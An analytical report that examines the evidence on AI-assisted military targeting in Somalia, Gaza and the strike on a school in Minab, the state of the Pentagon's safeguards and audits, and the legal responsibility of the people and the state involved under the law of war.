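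The change per strike is also uncertain because the counts are small, at about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and perhaps 31 to 34 of 153 (a little over one in five). If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap this wide roughly one time in five. The average number of deaths is even more erratic, since a single very deadly strike can shift it.

A bigger problem is that other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2019), this lifted an earlier requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. A retired brigadier general told the site that the burden of proof for who could be targeted had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used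 more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI.

The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both stricter and looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would keep the rules more consistent, but nine months might include too few strikes to be informative.

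Troops may also have made little use of Maven at first. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and Manson comments that it "may as well have been in a closet". The operators later found it sometimes helpful for detecting people and vehicles. Maven therefore could not have affected strikes for an unknown part of the "after" period.

According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the last year of the comparison may reflect a different way of collecting reports. In late 2025, the same page put civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The study's minimum for just four of those years, 104, is higher than the low end of that range. The study probably includes alleged strikes that the Airwars estimate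 leaves out, or Airwars has since revised its records. The choice of which allegations to include could therefore affect the result.

One of Maven's goals was to find more targets faster, so the software may have contributed to the rise in strikes. If it did, the deaths in the strikes it made possible are partly its effect, and dividing deaths by the number of strikes hides them. If the looser rules produced the extra strikes instead, dividing is appropriate. The study cannot separate these two causes, and Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

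The study's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. Its headlines place the arrival of AI next to the rise in deaths, which suggests a stronger conclusion that the data do not support. In its reply, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

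Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 is the largest known use of AI to generate targets. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes three tools, which Israel later also used in southern Lebanon. The Gospel identifies buildings that militants may be using. Lavender identifies suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, and Where's Daddy tracks them. Membership of an armed group, unlike a tank, is not visible in a picture, so Lavender has to infer it from a person's data, and nobody may ever learn whether the inference was right.

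In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It has also said that human analysts make the final targeting decisions and that these comply with the law of armed conflict.

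The denial and the reports conflict less than they seem to, because an analyst who takes 20 seconds still formally makes the final decision. The error rate is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests, because it comes from anonymous officers and depends on what they counted as an error. If it is roughly right, though, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people on the list would not belong there, and 20 seconds is hardly enough time to identify them.

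Even a target list with no errors would not have protected bystanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Washington Post investigation, writes that Israel reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept from one to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. Ten strikes on correctly identified operatives could then kill up to 150 bystanders without exceeding the limit. If one in ten identifications were wrong, one of the ten targets would also be the wrong person. The limit set by commanders could therefore account for far more deaths than the software's mistakes.

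AI may have mattered more by keeping up the supply of targets. The Israeli air force had run short of targets in earlier wars in Gaza. This time, according to the same investigation, the military exhausted a list compiled over years and then used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes. This is the clearest evidence that AI can raise S. But as in Somalia, the rules became looser in the same period, and a government that wanted to bomb at that pace might have accepted poorer targets even without AI.

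Human review sometimes caught mistakes. Khlaaf describes an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model mistranslated a word for "payment" as a reference to a weapon's payload, and people were added to a target list as a result. Khlaaf expects reviewers under time pressure to miss similar mistakes, which is plausible, but reviewers caught the known example.

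### What a fair comparison would take

Researchers would first need to know how AI was used in each strike. A label such as "Maven used" would not be enough, because it would now fit almost any US strike. A useful record would show whether software had proposed the target, ranked it, matched it with a weapon or searched for civilians nearby, and whether a person had changed the result. The Pentagon can describe AI's contribution in aggregate. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reports. Public information about individual strikes is scarcer. Airwars described the US admission that it had killed one man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first admission by any military of civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes.

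The comparison would also need one method of counting the dead throughout. Official counts alone would not be enough, because looser rules can change who counts as a civilian. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that after the change in Somalia the military might classify more of the civilians it killed as combatants. Recorded harm could then fall while actual harm rose. Local reports can overstate the harm a force caused, because some are false and some blame the wrong force. The two kinds of count can converge. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official review that accepted that toll for two attacks in Yemen in 2025, after Airwars had documented the campaign strike by strike. But in Somalia, where repeating the study with newer software would be most informative, the US command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments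 of civilian harm in 2025. It had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

A fair comparison of strikes with and without AI would need similar rules and tempo in both groups. Researchers probably had their best opportunity when some commands had Maven and others did not, because they could have compared how harm changed in each. Now that every combatant command has Maven, they would have to compare individual functions. For example, they could compare strikes planned with and without an AI search for civilians, for the same type of target in the same month. They should report civilian deaths per strike and total civilian deaths separately, since a tool that lowers one may raise the other.

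Researchers would need to compare hundreds of strikes to tell whether AI changes the rate of civilian harm. Suppose that 20 percent of strikes harm civilians and AI halves this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 comparable strikes in each group. If AI only reduced the rate to 15 percent, they would need about 900 in each group. Shabibi's study covers 217 Somali strikes in total, so it could have missed a real benefit or harm of moderate size. The campaign against Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, would be large enough if the records exist.

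The Pentagon could also run a cheaper test that puts nobody at risk. It would give the software old target files, some from attacks later found to have hit civilians and some from attacks that did not. The files must contain nothing added after the strike, or the software could simply find news of it. Investigators would count how many of the files from attacks that hit civilians the software flagged, and how many of the others it flagged by mistake. This would measure whether the software gives a warning, but not whether a hurried commander would act on it.

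Every version of the test depends on finding out who was hit. If staff approve a strike on the kind of unchallenged assumption that Larry Lewis blames for many civilian casualties, and later assess it with the same data, they will usually keep the assumption and record the strike as a success. Checking the effects of AI therefore requires evidence gathered after the strike that did not go into the decision, such as witness accounts, hospital records and photographs taken on the ground. Strikes planned without AI need the same check, because closer scrutiny of one group would make it look more dangerous.

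## Which safeguards should have caught the error, and what state were they in?

Several checks in the targeting process, including vetting and comparison with the no-strike list, could have caught the school's outdated record. The Pentagon also had broader safeguards against faulty AI and civilian harm. The best known, a directive on autonomous weapons, probably did not apply to software that only recommends targets. The safeguard most likely to have identified the school was a staff of civilian harm specialists, which had lost most of its people in 2025.

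| Safeguard | How it might have exposed the old record | Does it cover decision support? | Condition in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | By making sure users knew what the software could not do | Probably not | In force |
| Responsible AI principles | By requiring defined uses, testing and monitoring | Yes | Guidance, with little more than half of the plan's tasks finished by April |
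| Civilian harm mitigation | By mapping schools and updating the no-strike list | Yes, whatever tools planners use | About 90 percent gone, according to former staff |
| Operational testing | By measuring how many stale records the software misses | Partly | No public figures on how many stale records Maven missed |

### Directive 3000.09 and "human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. It permits fully autonomous weapons, most of them only after a review by senior officials.

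On the most natural reading, the directive applies to the Tomahawk but not to Maven, the software that helped prepare the target list. The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven neither carries nor fires munitions. The glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. That definition includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected ones, which is close to what Maven reportedly does, but it covers these functions only when they are part of a weapon system.

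If commanders can identify a target and act on it in one system, as Cameron Stanley said, Maven is harder to treat as separate from the weapons, which supports the broader reading. The directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the department's general dictionary, and no public Pentagon ruling settles whether the term covers Maven.

Even under the broader reading, only some of the directive's protections would have applied. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them, but semi-autonomous systems with no autonomous mode are exempt. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that somebody is watching for changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to a failure. This check is the closest the directive comes to a rule about stale data, and a tool that advises people does not have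 to pass it.

The general duties would still have applied. The most relevant is the training duty, which requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and to make sure that commanders understand its limitations. It is meant to prevent misunderstandings like that of some Central Command staff, who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence when it had no such function. Maven was used in the war without a settled training programme.

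The directive is mainly meant to stop weapons from departing from their operators' intentions. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the press accounts are right, commanders at Minab intended to hit the building because they believed it was military, and the missile hit it. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a lawyer could argue that the strike still qualifies. Human judgment over the use of force was formally present, since the process required a commander to approve the target, but the commander did not have an accurate description of the building.

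Critics of the directive have mostly focused on other gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, and urged the Pentagon to limit waivers, which let the Deputy Secretary set aside the senior review when military need is urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, objects that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. These complaints are reasonable, but an autonomous weapons policy with no waivers and perfect definitions could still leave out a system that gives its user a list.

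### The responsible AI principles

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI have a wider reach, because they apply to the department's AI in general. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020, and the directive reproduces them under five headings:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
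- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

If Central Command staff relied on Maven to catch stale records, they were using it for something that, according to Palantir, it was never meant to do. Under the reliability principle, somebody should have either defined and tested that use or told staff that Maven did not check for stale records. Taking traceability seriously would also have meant letting planners see how old a record was and where it came from. The principles therefore apply to the reported failure much better than the directive does.

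They have little force. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense turned them into six "tenets" in a memo that stresses oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a later audit of the policy, told NPR that "it's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A 2022 implementation plan assigned 64 tasks to particular offices. The Pentagon's central AI office, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, writes the guidance, but the armed services and agencies must find the people and money to carry it out.

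In January 2026, weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026, reports that the strategy gave priority to speed and called for an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy also clarified that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon had used the term "responsible AI" for limits it placed on itself, and the term now also covered removing limits set by suppliers. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

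The strategy did not repeal the five principles, and it probably came too late to change how Maven worked on 28 February. It is better evidence of where the Pentagon was already heading. In August 2025 the department had moved its AI office, which previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By the autumn of 2026, a "Super Intelligence Office" whose mission was to enable an "SI-First" military was supporting Maven, according to a release carried by Soldier Systems (2026).

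### The October 2026 audit

A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was applying its responsible AI guidance. The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one of its AI projects, and they updated their summaries of the projects until March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the targeting database, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition. Central Command is not on the list.

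The table lists the main safeguards that should have caught the error and the state they were in, as reported by Bot Mutiny, NPR and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements in line with the responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
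| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps |

The four projects with no identified risks may not be safer than the other six. Any system used in a war has some operational risk, so perhaps nobody had looked for it yet. Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes the gaps less alarming. GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more.

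Two of the written comments are more relevant to targeting than the totals. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much sensitive military work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Staff who can't run the Pentagon's own checks or examine a supplier's model have to accept much about it without verification.

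The auditors' findings on the central AI office are easier to generalise because the Pentagon has only one such office. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the office's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. In February 2026, the month of the strike, three were filled. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised.

The office's records showed in April that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's goals of completing 56 percent (about 36 tasks) by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent (about 49) by 2025 and 84 percent (about 54) by 2026. With 35 done, the Pentagon was still one short of its target for September 2024. The tasks also differ in importance, and one of the first completed was just to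 appoint people to lead the others. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether the department was using AI responsibly as a result.

The department's coordinating body, the Responsible AI Working Council, had also lapsed. Created in May 2021, it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council was meeting again by the time of the war, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.

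GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. On 22 October, eight days after publication, a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither. Eight days is too short a time to prove bad faith, but the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked when it would act. Earlier GAO recommendations, on collaboration over AI and on defining the AI workforce, were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

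It is hard to say how much any of this mattered at Minab. The Responsible AI Division writes guidance and builds tools but does not review targets, so even with ten people it would not have noticed a playground in southern Iran. A stronger division might have insisted on monitoring, or on clear instructions about what Maven does not check, and those might have reached the right people at Central Command. That chain has too many steps to call the seven empty posts a cause of the strike. But they do show how few people the Pentagon had assigned to work on such safeguards while it was giving Maven to every combatant command.

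### Civilian harm mitigation

The civilian harm mitigation programme covers any strike, whether or not AI played a part, and its staff would have had the most direct reason to look for a school. The Pentagon had discussed better protection for civilians for years, notably after a US gunship killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin pushed for changes that led to an action plan in 2022 and a formal Defense Department instruction, which gave the programme a firmer institutional basis than the responsible AI memo had.

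The main source on the programme's fate is a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica. It reports that about 200 people worked on the programme. Roughly 30 were at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub near the Pentagon. Others joined the staffs of regional commands, with Central Command among the first. Before a campaign, they were to map where civilians lived, worked and gathered, analyse the risks to them, and check and update the no-strike list. After a strike, they were to help establish what had gone wrong and use the lessons in training.

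Unlike the other checks on a target, this mapping doesn't start with the database label, which could have mattered at Minab. Staff first locate schools and hospitals, ideally from local sources, and then check which of them are on or near a target. They may therefore find a school even if the database calls the building a barracks, unless they build their map from the same database. ProPublica reports, citing visual investigations, that maps had marked the Minab building as a school since at least 2013. That was before the wall went up, so either the school opened while the building was still inside the military compound or the date is too early. Either way, a public map could have exposed the error years before the war.

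By the time of the war, few people were left to do this. Former personnel told ProPublica that the programme had lost around 90 percent of its staff, which would leave about 20 of the 200, and that most commands had no more than one adviser. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although "a handful" of the lost posts were later refilled to help with the Iran campaign. It is unclear whether the replacements arrived before 28 February. The Center of Excellence still existed, because the Pentagon cannot close it without Congress, but Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, said it had "no mission or mandate or budget".

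The 90 percent figure is an estimate by people who lost their jobs or saw colleagues lose theirs, so they have an interest in showing that the work was valuable. The cut at Central Command is better supported, because Admiral Cooper confirmed to the Senate in May that his team had shrunk.

If ten advisers had each spent 60 eight-hour days before the war on the opening day's thousand targets, they would have had roughly 4.8 hours for each target. One adviser would have had roughly 29 minutes. In practice they would have had less time, because advisers have other duties and planners were adding targets until late in the process. But even one person could have compared a list of schools with the list of targets, if someone had asked for it and the list of schools came from a good source.

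The Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions, so its reasons for the cuts can only be inferred from its leaders' other statements. Hegseth made "lethality" the department's priority, and has long regarded rules of engagement and similar limits as an obstacle to the "warrior ethos". The cuts also came as the new administration was promising to shrink the federal government. Other senior figures praised the programme. General Dan Caine wrote during his Senate confirmation to lead the Joint Chiefs of Staff that commanders saw benefits from it, and Cooper told Congress in the summer of 2025 that he wanted to make its ideas "part of our culture".

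Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that another layer of oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. They are right that the programme repeated some existing duties. For instance, doctrine already required staff to verify the no-strike list. But such duties protect civilians only if staff have time to carry them out, and at Minab the existing procedures missed the school. The concern about speed is stronger for a launcher that may drive away within the hour than for a building that planners could have checked months in advance.

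It is unclear whether a full team would have found the school. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year, but no published evaluation tests that claim. Central Command's wrong record also went uncorrected while its team was at full strength, so nobody can treat the cuts as the whole explanation. A full team might still have found the school, since the detailed mapping was supposed to begin when an order to plan a campaign came down, and the team may have had no reason to study Minab before then.

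Public accounts do not show whether anyone from the civilian harm staff took part in the review of the Minab site. They also do not show whether the school was on the no-strike list, which ProPublica called a key question in March. The officials who described the internal review to Bloomberg named staffing cuts among the causes. Their account is the best available evidence that the cuts mattered, although published summaries of it do not identify any check that was missed for lack of staff.

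The administration had also weakened two other safeguards, review by military lawyers and senior approval. Hegseth dismissed the services' top uniformed lawyers a month after taking office, and has called military lawyers "roadblocks". According to ProPublica, Trump and his aides also lowered the level at which officers can authorise lethal force. Neither change is likely to have decided the outcome at Minab. Lawyers at Central Command would have read the same folder as everyone else, and because the record showed a military building, the estimate of civilian harm would probably have been too low to require a decision by the Secretary or the President.

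### Testing

Staff can rely on software sensibly only if someone has measured what it misses. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapon systems are tested rigorously and realistically.

Maven has few published test results. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven's object recognition with that of human analysts in 2024, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later accredited one of its models. Neither is an outside tester, since the corps uses Maven and the agency runs part of it. More importantly, object recognition was not the skill that mattered at Minab. It would be more useful to know what share of outdated records Maven flagged and how often busy users acted on the flags, but no such figures are public.

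The difficulty extends beyond Maven. In April 2026 GAO listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main challenges for federal agencies that buy AI. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* shows that GAO drew partly on officials who work on Maven, but the list covers several agencies and is not an assessment of any one system.

Four months earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had recommended that the Pentagon's weapons testers have a say while officials are still deciding how to acquire a system, the same lesson Ding drew from the Patriot. The Pentagon agreed with GAO, but in March 2026 it was still planning the revision of its policies, according to GAO.

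Directive 3000.09 requires the military to retest a weapon system after changing its software, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The changes reportedly made to Maven since the strike include a function that flags inconsistent intelligence. If Maven is not a weapon system, the directive does not require anyone to test that function, and staff may come to depend on it before they know how many old records it misses.

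## Who is legally responsible when a recommended target turns out to be a school?

The people who plan and approve an attack, and the state they serve, are legally responsible for it, even if software recommended the target. The facts reported so far make a strong case that the United States broke the law of war at Minab. The case against any individual is weaker, because a war crime generally requires intent or at least recklessness, and most of the known failures look like carelessness. A UN mission has nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Two legal commentators find the mission's reasoning unconvincing or incomplete, and no international court could easily hear the case.

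### What the law requires before an attack

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Iran and Israel have not joined it, so it does not bind them as a treaty. But its core rules on targeting generally reflect customary law, according to a guide to the Iran war by Just Security, an online law journal. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, and it applies to all three countries. According to Kumar's *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026), the United States accepts that the general duty to take precautions is customary law. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has called for a war crimes investigation.

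Under the rule of distinction in Article 52 of the protocol, attackers may strike only military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Every other object is civilian, so, as Just Security points out, a building does not have to be on a list to be protected. The school at Minab was a civilian object whether or not it was on the no-strike list, and its military past made no difference by 2026.

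Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The article requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout planning as well as at the moment of approval.

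If there is doubt about whether a school or similar building is in military use, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that it is not. The Pentagon recognised a comparable duty in 2023, when it amended its Law of War Manual to require personnel to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption offers little protection when an officer's target folder describes a building as a barracks, because the officer has no doubt to resolve. Only a check of the building could have raised doubt, so most of the legal argument about Minab concerns the duty to verify.

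Courts judge attackers by what a reasonable person in their position would have concluded, not by what was learned afterwards. A US tribunal at Nuremberg took this approach in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying property in northern Norway. Rendulic had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. Under that test, attackers may not strike an object unless the information available to them makes it reasonable to believe that it serves a military purpose.

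Article 57 requires attackers to gather what information they feasibly can, so "available" information covers more than the papers already on the commander's desk. Otherwise, attackers could protect themselves by not looking any further.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake can violate the law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) argues that the rule of distinction is objective, so an attack on a civilian object violates it even if the attacker sincerely believed the object was military. The United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which an attacker who reasonably believed the object was military does not violate the rule. The two views lead to different results only if the belief was reasonable, and whether it was reasonable at Minab depends on what US forces did to check it.

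### Applying the test to Minab

Most of the reported facts count against the United States. The target was a fixed building that satellites could photograph, and the US and Israeli governments chose when the war would begin. Recent satellite images, including one analysed by Amnesty International (2026), already showed a walled-off school. According to Just Security, a target file years out of date is difficult to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. Kumar argues that any reasonable commander would have required regularly updated satellite imagery because there might be no time to collect it later.

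The United States has a possible defence. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, warns against inferring from civilian harm alone that attackers failed to do everything feasible. Under the Pentagon's manual, mistakes and accidents are similarly insufficient by themselves to show a violation. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign reasoned that precautions which work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they sometimes fail. The United States could argue that one known wrongful strike among more than 13,000 targets meets that standard. However, the count of wrongful strikes may be incomplete, and a low overall error rate does little to excuse omitting an easy check on a particular building.

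Feasibility also depends on who does the checking. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes (an invented figure) to compare a site's record with a recent photograph. Checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten analysts, and checking 13,000 would take them about eight weeks. An officer with a few minutes for each file on the first day of the war could not have made these checks, but the US military could have made them beforehand. Legal commentators quoted by Kumar point out that the duty to gather information in advance can reach the highest levels of command, because senior leaders control the time and staff.

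The table applies the test to each group involved. The answers are tentative and assume that the press accounts are accurate.

| Group | What they reportedly had | What they could feasibly have done | Did they meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts responsible for the database entry | Years of satellite images and possibly the 2019 note | Look at the site again at any time in ten years | Probably not, though they may not count as planning the attack |
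| Central Command officers who set the coordinates | An old military label and probably access to newer images | Compare the label with one recent image | Probably not, unless they had good reason to think that somebody else had done so |
| Commanders who approved the list | A summary and, according to CNN's sources, warnings about old data | Hold back fixed sites until someone had rechecked them | Probably not if they bypassed the warnings, otherwise unclear |
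| Crew who launched the missiles | Coordinates and a mission plan | Almost nothing | Probably yes |

Responsibility for the follow-up strikes is a separate problem. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound and the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission counted two hits on the school, the second on an upper floor where children had gone. On either account, someone who saw the result of the first strike might have had reason to stop the next. But the mission described the interval as brief, so there may have been no time to assess that result. If planners scheduled the missiles together, the better legal question is whether they should have done so for a building nobody had recently checked.

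Iran also had duties to protect its civilians. The editor introducing Boothby's (2026) analysis, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, asks why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Amnesty International (2026) has called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. But a defender's failure to protect its civilians does not release the attacker from the duty to verify its targets.

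### Can a database or Maven do the verifying?

No commander can inspect a thousand buildings, so armed forces have to rely on records and on other people's checks, and the law has never forbidden this. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign concluded that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials from another agency had given them wrong information. Officers at Central Command could make the same argument about information from the DIA. Using AI does not change the principle. Blanchard and Bruun write that the law of war is broadly understood to let people use automated tools to support the judgments it requires of them.

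But the committee was considering whether individuals were guilty of crimes. A state still has a duty to verify when one of its agencies passes an error to another. Reliance also has to be reasonable, and US auditors had reported the database's deficiencies years before the war. If CNN's sources are right, the system also displayed warnings that its data were old. Just Security argues that US doctrine requires current data and a review of all sources of intelligence, and that officers may not simply accept a code already in a database.

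Relying on Maven is harder to justify, because Palantir denies any responsibility for finding faults in the intelligence. If Maven took the building's label from the official database, it provided no second check. Just Security warns that a tool used this way may have "laundered" the old error into the strike plan by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Blanchard and Bruun place the legal limit at human agency, which roughly means that people must be able to foresee and control the effects of the systems they use. They worry that automation bias can turn a reviewer into a passive approver. Their limit is vague and comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. A more practical standard would count reliance on a tool as verification only if the tool tests the fact in question and its users have good reason to believe it does so well. Software that compared each record with a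 current image could qualify if testers had shown that it caught most changed buildings. In the Minab case, looking up the site in the database could establish only what the United States had once believed about it.

An automated recommendation has no legal standing of its own. Article 57 places its duties on the people who plan or decide on attacks, and software is not a person in law. States agree that their use of AI decision support must comply with international law, so they cannot exempt its output. A recommendation is best understood as evidence, like a tip from an informer, and its weight should depend on how reliable its source has proved. It cannot make a school a military objective, and it is not an order, so nobody can claim to have been obeying it. It may still help a defendant show what they honestly believed, if they had good reason to trust it.

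### The state's duty to repair

A state that violates the law of war must make full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation, rehabilitation and other appropriate redress. The United States accepted an early version of this duty in the Hague Convention of 1907, which makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The state is responsible even if nobody identifies a guilty officer. It is also responsible if one official noticed that the site had changed and another approved the target without knowing it, because both acted for the same state.

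The United States owes reparation only if the strike violated international law. If the rule of distinction is objective, hitting the school was itself a violation. On the US reading, a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation, so the United States would owe reparation only if it had also failed to take feasible precautions. The families' legal claim may therefore depend on Pentagon records of who checked what. Even a proven violation does not guarantee them compensation. Crootof notes that a state can be liable under international law without any payment reaching the individual civilians it harmed.

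### When a mistake becomes a crime

Not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. Kumar explains that a failure to take precautions is not a "grave breach", the category of violations that are always war crimes. For it to be a war crime, a court would have to find that the violation was serious, with grave consequences for the victims, and that the person responsible acted willfully. The number of deaths at Minab would easily meet the first condition, but lawyers disagree about what "willfully" means.

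Criminal lawyers distinguish intent from recklessness and negligence. An officer who attacked the building knowing that it was a working school would have acted with intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. A reckless officer knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead, while a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not.

Considerable legal authority supports the view that recklessness is enough for guilt. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of customary law, defines willful acts as intentional or reckless. The judges in the Galić case ruled that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town and takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. If civilians die, that person is guilty even without having wanted their deaths.

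The opposing view rests mainly on the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). Its Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that even gross negligence does not meet that standard. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions whether the recklessness standard deserves its wide acceptance in customary law. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After the 2015 strike on the Kunduz hospital, US investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but declined to call the violations war crimes because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

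These positions differ partly because they rest on different texts. The Yugoslavia tribunal was interpreting "wilful", the word used in the Additional Protocols, whereas the states that drafted the Rome Statute chose a stricter general rule. Recklessness is therefore more likely to be the standard in customary law than at the ICC or in a US court-martial.

Even a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt would need to find a person who knew of the risk. The gunner in Cassese's example knows that civilians live in the town. An officer who believed the label on the school's record did not know of a comparable danger, and was at most negligent. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings come closest to recklessness, but it is hard to say how large a risk they knowingly took. If we again suppose that 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the risk for any one building would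 be one in 100, which a court might not consider substantial, but a list of 1,000 targets would almost certainly contain at least one wrong entry. A court would probably consider the risk to the single building first, because that is where people died, and this would favour the commanders. But if a commander approved the whole list at once, that was also the time to ask for a recheck.

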